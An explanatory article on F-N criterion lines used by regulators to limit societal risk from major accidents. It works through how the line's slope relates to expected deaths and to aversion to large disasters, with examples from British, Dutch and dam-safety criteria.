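# The slope of F-N criterion lines and aversion to large disasters

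## What is an F-N criterion line?

An F-N criterion line is a limit on how often deadly accidents may happen, drawn as a straight line on a chart. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N. The vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The line slopes down to the right because regulators tolerate very deadly accidents only if they are rarer than less deadly ones. Regulators have drawn such lines for chemical plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and for dams in North America. The lines differ in height and steepness, and the steepness determines how much rarer accidents must be as the death toll grows.

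The line is meant to control societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies, has its own limits. Suppose there are two identical tanks of toxic gas, one beside a cottage and the other beside a block of flats with 300 residents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a leak that kills everyone next door. Every neighbour bears the same individual risk. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set the upper limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), so both tanks pass easily. But a leak beside the flats would kill 300 people instead of one household. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, says the individual limit is there for fairness, so that nobody bears a disproportionate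 share of the danger, and the societal limit is there to restrain large-scale accidents.

### Building an F-N curve

To compare a hazard with the line, an analyst first has to draw the hazard's own F-N curve. For example, a hypothetical chemical plant has four possible accidents. Analysts expect a flash fire that kills 2 workers once every 400 years, a tank explosion that kills 10 people once every 2,500 years, and a gas release that kills 40 once every 12,500 years. The worst accident, a gas release on a night when the wind blows towards a housing estate, would kill 200 people, and they expect it once every 50,000 years.

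The analyst starts with the deadliest accident and adds the frequencies in order of decreasing deaths. Only the worst gas release kills 200 or more, so F(200) is its frequency, 0.00002 a year. Two accidents, including that release, kill 40 or more, so F(40) is the sum of their frequencies.

| Deaths N | Yearly frequency of this accident | F(N): yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
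| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 40 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |

F also has a value at death tolls that no accident on the list produces. F is the same at 100 deaths as at 200, because only one accident on the list kills 100 or more people, and it kills 200. So the curve is a staircase that never rises. It stays flat from 41 deaths to 200 and drops to zero after that.

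The area under the staircase is the expected number of deaths per year at the plant, averaged over the long run. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives the same figure, here 0.0162 a year, or about one death every 62 years. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the same textbook, includes a worked example of a curve built this way from two accidents. It also cautions that analysts rarely know the true distribution of damage, so they approximate it with a finite set of scenarios. Every F-N curve is therefore an estimate, and its right-hand end is usually based on accidents that have never happened at the site.

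### Why the line is straight

Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. A chart in *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the safety of many hydropower dams, runs from 1 death to 10,000 and from a frequency of 1 in 10 a year down to 1 in 100 million. With linear scales, almost all of that chart would be squashed against the axes and unreadable.

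The formula for a criterion line is

F(N) = C/N^α

where C sets the line's height and α its steepness. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log F = log C − α log N

which is the equation of a straight line, with log N as the horizontal coordinate, log F as the vertical one and a slope of −α. The risk consultant Niels Peter Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, writes the criterion in this form and reads C off the chart as the height at which the line meets N = 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. C is therefore the yearly frequency that the line permits for accidents with one or more deaths.

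When the number of deaths is ten times higher, a criterion line with a slope of −1 requires the frequency to be ten times lower, and a line with a slope of −2 requires it to be a hundred times lower.

### Fixing the line with a point and a slope

Regulators usually start by choosing an anchor point, which pairs a death toll with the highest frequency they will tolerate for it. To get C, they raise the death toll to the power α and multiply the result by the frequency.

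The British anchor is the running example here. HSE proposed in 2001, after a judgement by ministers about industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That is a point and nothing more. HSE did not give a slope in the same paragraph, and any number of lines pass through a single point. Two of them matter for what follows:

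- With a slope of −1, C = 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01, and the line is F = 0.01/N.
- With a slope of −2, C = 0.0002 × 50² = 0.5, and the line is F = 0.5/N².

HSE used the first line in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, which treated the point as lying on a line with a slope of −1. The second line is hypothetical, but the Dutch criterion for industrial installations also has a slope of −2, with a much lower C of 0.001.

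Changing the slope rotates the line around its anchor point. Above 50 deaths, the −2 line is stricter than the −1 line. It permits an accident with 500 or more deaths once every 500,000 years, while the −1 line permits one every 50,000 years. Below 50 deaths, the −2 line is more lenient. It permits an accident with one or more deaths every two years, which no British regulator would accept from a chemical plant, while the −1 line permits one every 100 years. A steeper line is therefore stricter only for death tolls above its anchor point. Some regulators also add a cut-off, a death toll or frequency at which the line stops.

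### Testing the plant

A plant meets the criterion if its whole F-N curve stays on or below the line. Checking the right-hand edge of each step in the curve is enough, because the step is flat while the line keeps falling, so the gap between them is narrowest at that edge.

| Deaths N | Plant's F(N) | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
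| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.00031 |
| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0000125 |

The plant passes at a slope of −1, with its frequencies between 40% and 60% of the limit at every step. At a slope of −2 it fails, but only because the accident with 200 deaths is 1.6 times as frequent as the line allows. The large margin at 2 deaths does not offset this. The operator could meet the −2 line by either reducing the frequency of that accident to below 1 in 80,000 a year or cutting its death toll to 158.

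The opposite result is also possible. If we remove the worst gas release and assume the flash fire happens once a century, F(2) is about 0.0105. This is more than double the limit set by the −1 line, so the plant fails that criterion, but it meets the −2 criterion at every N.

### Above, below and between the lines

HSE's framework divides risks into three regions, which two parallel lines separate on an F-N chart. A hazard above the upper line is intolerable, and HSE would rule it out whatever its benefits unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below the lower line, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE would not usually ask for further action, though operators must still take any reasonable precautions. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE placed the lower line at a hundredth of the frequency of the upper one. With a slope of −1, the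 lower line is F = 0.0001/N, which passes through 50 deaths at 1 in 500,000 a year.

The invented plant's curve lies entirely between the two lines. Here the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator lists further safety measures and adopts each one unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose a new valve would halve the frequency of the accident that kills 200, saving 0.002 expected deaths a year. HSE's guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so the valve's benefit is worth £3,300 a year. The guidance also mentions a multiplier of up to 10 for risks near the top of the region. With that multiplier, the operator might have to spend as much as £33,000 a year on the valve. HSE conceded that it was unclear how the multiplier should shrink as the risk falls.

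HSE described its figures for these boundaries as guidelines to be used with common sense, and it warned that the 50-death criterion might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The inspectors' guidance labelled the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high", and HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce improvements on grounds of societal risk alone. The framework is still current. HSE (2025) is republishing it as web pages and does not intend to change its principles.

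FERC's bands for dams look similar, with lines at F = 0.001/N and F = 0.00001/N. FERC adds a fourth region for accidents that would kill 1,000 or more people but have a yearly probability below one in a million, and it judges these case by case.

### Charts that look the same and are not

Some charts have a small f on the vertical axis in place of the capital F. The small letter stands for the frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths, with nothing added up. The frequency of exactly N deaths is the frequency of N or more minus the frequency of N + 1 or more, so a hazard whose F-N curve follows C/N^α has

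f(N) = C/N^α − C/(N+1)^α ≈ αC/N^(α+1)

The slope is steeper by about one when a chart shows f, the frequency of exactly N deaths, instead of F, the frequency of N or more deaths. A hazard that runs exactly along the British −1 line, with some accident possible at every death toll, causes exactly 10 deaths with a frequency of 0.000091 a year and exactly 100 deaths with a frequency of 0.00000099 a year, about 92 times lower. On a chart of f against N, this hazard slopes at roughly −2. That figure is not comparable with the Dutch −2, which is the slope of a line on a chart of F against N.

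Most dam regulators that use risk estimates prefer F-N charts, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper in a hydropower journal. The best-known f-N charts come from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns several hundred large dams and dikes in the western United States. In its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011), the agency anchored its line at 1 death and 1 in 1,000 a year and gave it a slope of −1. The line resembles FERC's upper line, but its vertical axis shows the yearly probability that the dam fails. Under the agency's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), engineers plot each way the dam could fail as a separate dot, at its own probability and estimated death toll. One further marker stands for the whole dam, and its position depends on the total failure probability and the total expected deaths.

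The α + 1 rule does not convert Reclamation's slope into an F-N slope either, because the rule holds for a hazard spread smoothly over every possible death toll, and each dot on Reclamation's chart represents a whole accident scenario. Probability times deaths equals 0.001 along the chart's diagonal, so the diagonal limits expected deaths. For a dam that can fail in only one way, with a fixed death toll, f and F are the same number and the two kinds of chart agree.

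The two charts can disagree when there are several accidents, as they do for the invented plant. On a Reclamation-style chart with its diagonal at the British value of 0.01, each of the plant's four accidents falls below the diagonal, the largest contributing 0.005 expected deaths a year. The marker for the whole plant, at 0.0162, falls above it. The same plant met the criterion on the F-N chart, where the line had the same slope and the same C.

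FERC asks dam owners to use both charts, with the same 0.001 reference line on each. Its f-N chart shows a dam as a single dot at its total failure frequency and average death toll. The invented plant's dot would be at 0.003 a year and 5.4 deaths, though none of its accidents kills 5 people. Reclamation does not use such an average in its assessments because, it says, a dam cannot fail in an "average" manner. It has also avoided F-N charts because it does not think they convey unique information. Anyone can calculate the cumulative curve from the separate dots, so the F-N chart adds no data, but the choice of chart can still change whether a facility meets the criterion.

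A chart's name does not reliably show which type it is. Gexcon's *Societal Risk* (2024), a page in the manual for a risk-modelling program, uses "fN curve" for a cumulative plot, and Reclamation now calls its own f-N chart a "risk portrayal chart". Comparing two slopes therefore requires checking the label on each chart's vertical axis.

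## Does a slope of −1 mean that only expected deaths count?

If a hazard has only one possible accident, such as a tank that can fail in just one way and would then kill a fixed number of people, a line with a slope of −1 limits the expected deaths per year, and the size of the accident makes no difference. Most installations can have accidents of many sizes, and for them expected deaths alone don't determine whether they meet the criterion. One plant can stay under the line while another with fewer expected deaths crosses it.

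### One accident with a fixed death toll

Suppose the only possible accident at a site kills n people and happens with frequency f. The F-N curve is then a single flat step, which comes closest to the line F = C/N at its right-hand edge, where N = n. The site meets the criterion if f is at most C/n, which is the same as

f × n ≤ C

The left-hand side is the site's expected deaths per year, so C, the height of the line at one death, is also the maximum expected deaths per year for a single-accident site that doesn't cross the line. On the British line, where C is 0.01, the accident could kill 1 person every 100 years, 50 people every 5,000 years or 1,000 people every 100,000 years, all of which average 0.01 deaths a year.

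This is why textbooks call the slope risk-neutral. TU Delft explains that such a line gives equal weight to the probability of an accident and the number of deaths. In the same chapter, it compares a system with a 0.01 probability per year of killing 1 person to one with a 0.0001 probability per year of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year and would sit exactly on the British line. Someone who thinks 100 deaths in one disaster are worse than 100 separate deaths would want a stricter limit for the second system, and a slope of −1 does not provide one.

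Høj describes the same neutrality in money. In the cost-benefit calculation that corresponds to a slope of −1, each death counts for the same amount, 7 million Swiss francs in the example, whether the accident kills 1 person or 1,000.

### Adding up the F-N curve

For a site with several accidents, we need the expected deaths from the whole curve. There is an exact formula:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

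An accident that kills 3 people with frequency f adds f to F(1), F(2) and F(3), because it has at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3 deaths. It adds nothing to later terms, so it adds 3f to the sum of F(N), which is also its contribution to expected deaths. In the same way, an accident with n deaths is counted n times. If f(n) is the frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths, the sum of F(N) over all N therefore equals the sum of n × f(n) over all n, which is the expected number of deaths.

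The formula is the area under the staircase, cut into vertical strips one death wide. For the invented chemical plant from the previous section, it gives the same 0.0162 deaths a year as before:

| Death tolls N | Number of terms | F(N) in each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 3 to 10 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 11 to 40 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 41 to 200 | 160 | 0.00002 | 0.0032 |

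C can differ from expected deaths when a site has as few as two possible accidents. In the worked example from TU Delft, one accident kills 10 people with a probability of 0.01 a year and another kills 100 with a probability of 0.001. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.2. The lowest line with a slope of −1 that the curve does not cross has a C of 0.11, because F(10) is 0.011 and F(100) is 0.001. This line would limit a site with one possible accident to 0.11 expected deaths a year, but it allows 0.2 for the site with two.

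### A curve that lies along the line

The gap is widest when a site's curve touches the line at every death toll, up to the largest accident the site can have, Nmax. F(N) is then C/N all the way along, and the formula gives

expected deaths per year = C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax)

Mathematicians call the sum in brackets a harmonic sum. It is approximately ln Nmax + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is about 2% too low at an Nmax of 10 and 0.1% too low at 100. On the British line, with C at 0.01, the totals are:

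| Largest accident, Nmax | Harmonic sum | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.0293 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.0519 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.0749 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.0979 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 0.1439 |

Beyond the first few rows, each tenfold increase in Nmax adds about 2.3C. The range from 100 to 1,000 deaths has ten times as many terms as the range from 10 to 100, but each term is about a tenth as large, so the two ranges contribute nearly the same amount. The sum has no upper limit, because there is always another tenfold range to add, but it grows very slowly. Even if Nmax were 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the sum would be about 23C.

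Høj calculated this case with C = 0.01 and got 0.075 expected deaths, against 0.01 for any single accident that just touches the line. Two systems that are equally acceptable by the criterion can therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of 7.5, and Høj cites this as a reason not to use criterion lines to evaluate risk at all.

A cut-off can limit total expected deaths only if the regulator forbids larger accidents or the hazard cannot reach more people. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, list a Czech line for road tunnels that runs from 1 to 1,000 deaths and an Italian one with the same C of 0.1 and no upper end. If a line stops at 1,000 deaths but larger accidents remain possible, the total can be far higher. For example, if the British line stopped there, a site could meet it and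 still have accidents that kill a million people at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, which alone would add 10 expected deaths a year.

Few sites will have a curve that touches the line everywhere, but some curves are nearly parallel to it. In *QuickFN*, Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004) developed a shortcut for HSE to estimate the societal risk of chemical sites. They calculated full curves for two model installations, using 51 accident scenarios for a chlorine store and 69 for a hydrogen fluoride store. They then kept only the scenarios that mattered for the largest accidents and drew the part of the curve below a tenth of Nmax as a straight line with a slope of −1. The straight part was somewhat lower than the full curve, but they judged it a reasonable approximation. If a site like this were close to the British line, its expected deaths could well be several times C.

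Spouge and Skjong use the harmonic sum in the opposite direction. They start with a benchmark for the expected deaths on a passenger ship and divide it by the harmonic sum to get C for a line with a slope of −1. For a ship with 1,000 passengers, the benchmark is about 0.037 deaths a year, and dividing it by 7.5 gives a C of about 0.005. If they had used the benchmark itself as C, a ship whose curve followed the line would have 7.5 times the intended number of expected deaths. They multiply the benchmark by 0.16 for a small cruise ship with 270 passengers and by 0.11 for a large one with 4,622, and they consider this variation small compared with the other uncertainties in their method.

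These totals all assume that the vertical axis shows F. If a regulator instead drew a line C/n for the frequency of exactly n deaths, each death toll would contribute C expected deaths a year, and a hazard lying along that line up to 1,000 deaths would have 1,000C expected deaths a year. The same ambiguity arose in nuclear engineering over a well-known limit line for reactor accidents, which other writers had reinterpreted in several ways. *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk* (Munera and Yadigaroglu, 1986) showed that this line is a probability density, so the area under it is proportional to probability, whereas the area under an F-N curve is the expected number of deaths.

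### Two British figures

This arithmetic can be checked against HSE's withdrawn guidance for inspectors, which *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) dates to 2012. HSE told inspectors to judge societal risk by potential loss of life (PLL), the British name for expected deaths per year, because researchers had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. It converted its upper line into a PLL of 75,000 and its lower line into a PLL of 520.

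These figures have no unit, and no chemical site kills 75,000 people a year on average. They make sense in chances per million per year, a unit that HSE often uses. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from HSE's hazardous installations directorate, gives the British anchor point as 50 deaths at 200 chances per million per year. In this unit, C is 10,000 for the upper line and 100 for the lower one.

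| Line | C, chances per million per year | Sum ends at | Harmonic sum | Result | HSE's PLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 10,000 | 1,000 deaths | 7.485 | 74,850 | 75,000 |
| Lower | 100 | 100 deaths | 5.187 | 519 | 520 |

In ordinary units, the two boundaries are 0.0749 and 0.000519 deaths a year.

The end points of 1,000 and 100 deaths are inferred, because HSE did not state where it stopped the sums. The upper sum rounds to 75,000 only if it ends between about 970 and 1,070 deaths, and the lower one rounds to 520 only if it ends between 97 and 106. The end points must also differ because the lower line is at a hundredth of the upper one. With a shared end point, the upper PLL would be exactly 100 times the lower one, but it is 144 times as large.

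HSE also converted the lines into a risk integral that gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths, and got values of about 500,000 and 2,000, a ratio of 250. If the integral raises each death toll to the power 1.4 before multiplying it by the frequency, the same end points give about 520,000 and 1,900, which agree with HSE's values to one significant figure. It is unclear why HSE would have stopped the lower line at 100 deaths.

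Replacing the line with a PLL value changed the test. The upper PLL boundary is the total for a site whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, but a site with only one possible accident can reach that total through that accident alone. At 0.0749 deaths a year, the boundary would permit an accident that kills 50 people about once every 670 years, whereas the anchor point from which HSE derived it permits one every 5,000 years. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once every 1,000 years would therefore be below the PLL boundary but above the line by a factor of five.

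### Equal expected deaths, different results

The two hypothetical sites below have equal expected deaths, but only one of them meets the British criterion. Site A has a single possible accident, which kills 37 people once every 1,000 years. Site B has four possible accidents:

| Deaths N | Yearly frequency of this accident | F(N) | Limit, 0.01/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
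| 100 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Both sites have 0.037 expected deaths a year. Site B's worst accident would kill 1,000 people, but the site passes because its curve touches the line four times and never crosses it. Site A fails because the line permits an accident with 37 deaths only once every 3,700 years. If site A's accident killed 20 people instead of 37, the site would have 0.02 expected deaths a year, little more than half as many as site B, but the accident would still be twice as frequent as the line permits.

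Two bounds describe when this can happen. Every accident counted in F(N) kills at least N people, so N × F(N) can never exceed the site's expected deaths. A site with C expected deaths or fewer therefore cannot cross the line. At the other end, no site can stay under the line with more expected deaths than C times the harmonic sum. For British sites that could kill up to 1,000 people, this means:

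- With up to 0.01 expected deaths a year, a site always passes.
- With more than 0.075, it always fails.
- In between, the result depends on how the deaths are spread over accidents of different sizes.

The invented chemical plant, at 0.0162, is in the middle range and happens to pass. So a slope of −1 is neutral between single accidents of different sizes, but it does not rank whole installations by expected deaths.

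### Only the worst point matters

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), the statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) summarize the reasoning in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. A site passes if the largest ratio of its F(N) to the limit, across all death tolls, is 1 or less, so the rest of the curve has no effect on the result.

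For the invented plant, the ratios on the British line are 0.6 at 2 deaths, 0.5 at 10, and 0.4 at both 40 and 200, so the flash fire that kills 2 workers determines how close the plant is to the limit. Suppose the operator can afford only one of two improvements. Eliminating the worst gas release would save 0.004 expected deaths a year, but would only reduce the largest ratio from 0.6 to 0.596. Halving the frequency of the flash fire would save 0.0025 expected deaths a year and reduce the largest ratio to 0.5. Under a stricter line with a C of 0.0055, the plant would fail, and only the second improvement would bring it under the line, although the first would save more lives. Spouge and Skjong, citing Evans and Verlander's analysis, write that F-N criteria tend to result in more deaths than cost-benefit optimisation without them.

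Evans and Verlander's charge of inconsistency is about judging two systems together. They argue that if each system is exactly at its limit, the pair should be exactly at the combined limit. In an example from Evans and Høj, the line is F = 1/N. One system kills 10 people every 10 years and the other kills 100 people every 100 years, so each touches the line once. The combined limit is 2/N. The pair comes closest to it at 10 deaths, where its frequency is 0.11 a year and the limit is 0.2, so it reaches only 55% of the limit. Two systems that are each just tolerable therefore become comfortably tolerable when judged together, though neither has changed.

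A limit on expected deaths does not have this problem, because expected deaths add up. Each system in the example has 1 expected death a year, so the pair has 2, and the combined limit is also 2. Evans and Verlander would replace criterion lines with a rule of minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. If harm is proportional to the number of deaths, this is the same as minimising expected deaths.

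O'Donnell, comparing measures of societal risk for HSE, described PLL as easy to understand but less informative than an F-N curve. An inspector who knew only that sites A and B each have a PLL of 0.037 could not tell which could have an accident that kills 1,000 people. O'Donnell also noted the concern that F-N curves are poor decision tools, but listed no significant disadvantage for them.

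## How much aversion to large disasters does a slope of −2 express?

On a line with a slope of −2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. Each of the 100 deaths therefore has 100 times the weight of a death in an accident with no other victims, and in an accident that kills 1,000 people, each death has 1,000 times that weight. Treating one accident with n deaths as worse than n accidents with one death each is called catastrophe aversion, or scale aversion in British documents, and a slope of −2 is a very strong form of it. But these weights are exact only for sites with a single possible accident, and a steep line can be lenient about small accidents.

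### The weight on each death

The weights follow from the test for a site whose only possible accident kills n people with frequency f. At a slope of −1, the site passes if f × n is at most C. For any slope, the condition is

f × n^α ≤ C

The term n^α equals n × n^(α−1), where n is the number of deaths and n^(α−1) is the weight on each death relative to a death in an accident that kills one person.

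| Deaths in the accident | Weight per death, α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |

The slope also determines how many small accidents count as much as one large one. At a slope of −α, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 100^α accidents that kill 10 each, because its death toll is 100 times as large. That is 100 small accidents at a slope of −1, 1,000 at −1.5 and 10,000 at −2. A regulator who took the −2 line literally would therefore be indifferent between one accident that kills 1,000 people and 10,000 small accidents that kill 100,000 in total.

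C cancels out of this comparison, so the Dutch line and the hypothetical British line with a slope of −2 express the same aversion, although the Dutch line is 500 times lower.

Høj translates the weights into money. If preventing a death in a one-death accident is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 makes preventing each death worth 70 million francs in an accident that kills 10 people and 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. The larger accident would then count as a loss of 7 trillion francs, when the world's yearly output was less than 100 trillion. At 7 million francs each, the 1,000 deaths account for only 7 billion of that loss. The other 99.9% would have to represent indirect consequences, the further damage that a disaster does to society. Høj thinks analysts should estimate those consequences directly instead of using the slope to account for them.

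Other attempts to adjust the value of a life for the size of an accident have produced much smaller differences. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981) describes a model by Sam Bodily that accounts for factors including the number of casualties per accident, how many people share the risk and how voluntary it is. In Bodily's examples, the effective value of a life varied by 170%.

The choice of α can change which accident an operator should worry about most. At the invented chemical plant, the worst gas release, with 200 deaths, accounts for 25% of expected deaths. Its share rises to 59% if we weight each accident by n^1.5 instead of n, and to 82% with n². Eliminating that release would reduce expected deaths 1.6 times as much as halving the frequency of the flash fire that kills 2 workers, but it would reduce the n²-weighted total 160 times as much.

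### Steeper lines can permit more deaths

The table of weights uses a one-death accident as its unit. A regulator who anchors the line at 50 deaths could instead use the 50-death accident as the unit, which gives a death in a one-death accident a weight of 1/50. The relative weights are the same, but it is easier to see why a steep line is lenient below its anchor point.

For a site with one possible accident, the −2 line through the British anchor permits 0.5/n expected deaths a year, while the −1 line permits 0.01 whatever the size of the accident:

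| Deaths n | Accidents a year, slope −1 | Accidents a year, slope −2 | Expected deaths a year, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The difference is also large for a site whose curve touches the line at every death toll up to 1,000. Adding up F(N) for the −2 line gives

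0.5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.82 expected deaths a year

On the −1 line, a site's expected deaths total 0.075 a year. A regulator who kept the British anchor but changed the slope from −1 to −2, to be tougher on disasters, would allow the site 11 times as many.

The regulator could avoid this by also lowering C from 0.5 to about 0.046, so that the −2 line permits the same 0.075 expected deaths a year at a site like this. The two lines then cross between 4 and 5 deaths instead of at 50, and the steeper one permits an accident that kills 50 or more people only once in about 55,000 years. The Dutch line, with C at 0.001, is lower still. It is below the British −1 line at every death toll, and a site that followed it up to 1,000 deaths would have 0.0016 expected deaths a year. The slope sets only how the limit for one size of accident compares with the limit for another, so how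 strict a regulator is, even about large accidents, also depends on C.

### Equal harm in every tenfold range

On a line with a slope of −1, accidents with 10 to 99 deaths contribute about as many expected deaths as accidents with 100 to 999. On a line with a slope of −α, the two groups contribute about equally if we weight each accident with n deaths by n^α.

Suppose a site's F-N curve lies along the line C/N^α. The frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths is then about αC/n^(α+1). Multiplying by the weight n^α gives

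weighted harm from accidents with n deaths ≈ αC/n

The exponents cancel, so the weighted harm falls in proportion to 1/n whatever the slope. Each tenfold range of n therefore contributes about the same amount, αC ln 10, or 2.3αC.

The next table applies this to two sites whose curves follow the two lines through the British anchor and stop at 1,000 deaths. The bottom row covers only the largest possible accident.

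| Deaths per accident | Expected deaths a year, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year, slope −2 | Harm weighted by n², slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.019 | 0.725 | 1.65 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.023 | 0.088 | 2.22 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.075 | 0.82 | 6.66 |

The last column is nearly level from 10 deaths to 999. It is lower in the first row because the approximation is poor for very small accidents. By contrast, accidents with fewer than 10 deaths cause 88% of expected deaths on the −2 line, compared with 26% on the −1 line.

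The rule lets readers interpret a slope without considering individual accidents. A regulator who draws a −2 line and accepts a site whose F-N curve lies along it has accepted about ten times as many expected deaths from accidents in each tenfold range of death tolls as from those in the next range up. Someone who finds that ratio too high or too low has a reason to prefer another slope.

The totals have the same weakness as before. A site with a single accident passes only if its weighted harm is at most C, which is 0.5 on this line. The site in the table passes with 6.66, over 13 times as much. The invented chemical plant fails with only 0.98, because most of its weighted harm comes from one accident.

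### Is it risk aversion?

Economists and decision theorists use "risk aversion" in a narrower sense. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, illustrates it by comparing a one-gram grain of sand that has a 10% chance of falling on someone's head with a one-kilogram stone that has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, so a risk-neutral person would make the same effort to prevent either, while a risk-averse person would make more effort to prevent the stone from falling.

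Expected utility theory is the standard way to make aversion to large disasters precise. It assigns each outcome a disutility, a number for how bad it is, and evaluates a risky option by its average disutility, weighted by probability. People are risk-averse about deaths if each additional death adds more disutility than the one before. They would rather have 100 deaths for certain than a gamble that averages 100 deaths.

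Høj interprets a criterion line with a slope of −α by treating n^α as the disutility of n deaths. When α is greater than 1, each additional death adds more disutility than the last, so a straight line with a slope of −2 is consistent with risk aversion in the decision-theoretic sense. However, some boundaries that are steeper than −1 everywhere do not fit that definition.

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles studied risk aversion in acceptance criteria for the US Department of Energy around 1980. One of their reports, *Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, describes the attitude behind steep lines as a preference for many small accidents that kill 100 people in total over one accident that kills 100. Another, *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, showed that this attitude is weaker than risk aversion as decision theory defines it. The boundary between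 acceptable and unacceptable risks can therefore be a curve of varying slope and still express the same attitude, provided it is steeper than −1 throughout.

A regulator can prefer many small accidents to one large one without being risk-averse, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that a regulator's limit for single accidents has a slope of −2 up to 100 deaths and −1.1 above that. The corresponding disutility is n² up to 100 deaths and then grows in proportion to n^1.1. The disutility per death keeps rising, from 90 in an accident with 90 deaths to 100 at 100 deaths and about 101 at 110, so the regulator always prefers many small accidents to one large one with the same total deaths. Suppose the regulator must then choose between 100 deaths for certain and an even chance of 90 or 110. The certain outcome has a disutility of 10,000. The gamble's disutility is the average of 8,100 and about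 11,105, which is 9,603, so the regulator should take the gamble, but a risk-averse person would refuse it.

The preference for small accidents requires the average weight per death to increase with the size of the accident. Risk aversion is a stronger condition, because it requires the weight of each additional death to increase. Catastrophe aversion therefore gives a regulator a reason to choose a slope steeper than −1, but no reason to choose −2 over −1.2 or to keep the slope constant.

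### The line does not fix a unique measure of harm

Even a straight line does not fully determine the regulator's preferences. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a diagram for deciding where to build nuclear plants, plotting the probability of a release against the amount of radioactivity released. Momal writes the risk implied by Farmer's steeper line as p^0.66 × x, where p is the probability and x the size of the release, so releases with equal risk lie on a line with a slope of about −1.5. But p × x^1.5 produces the same lines and ranks all single accidents in the same order.

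A regulator who publishes only a criterion line has not chosen between the two formulas, which differ in how much a safety measure reduces risk. With p × x^1.5, halving the probability of an accident halves the risk. With p^0.66 × x, it reduces the risk by only 37%, and the operator would have to make the accident nearly three times rarer to halve the risk. Momal points out that the second formula goes beyond expected utility theory, in which risk is always proportional to probability.

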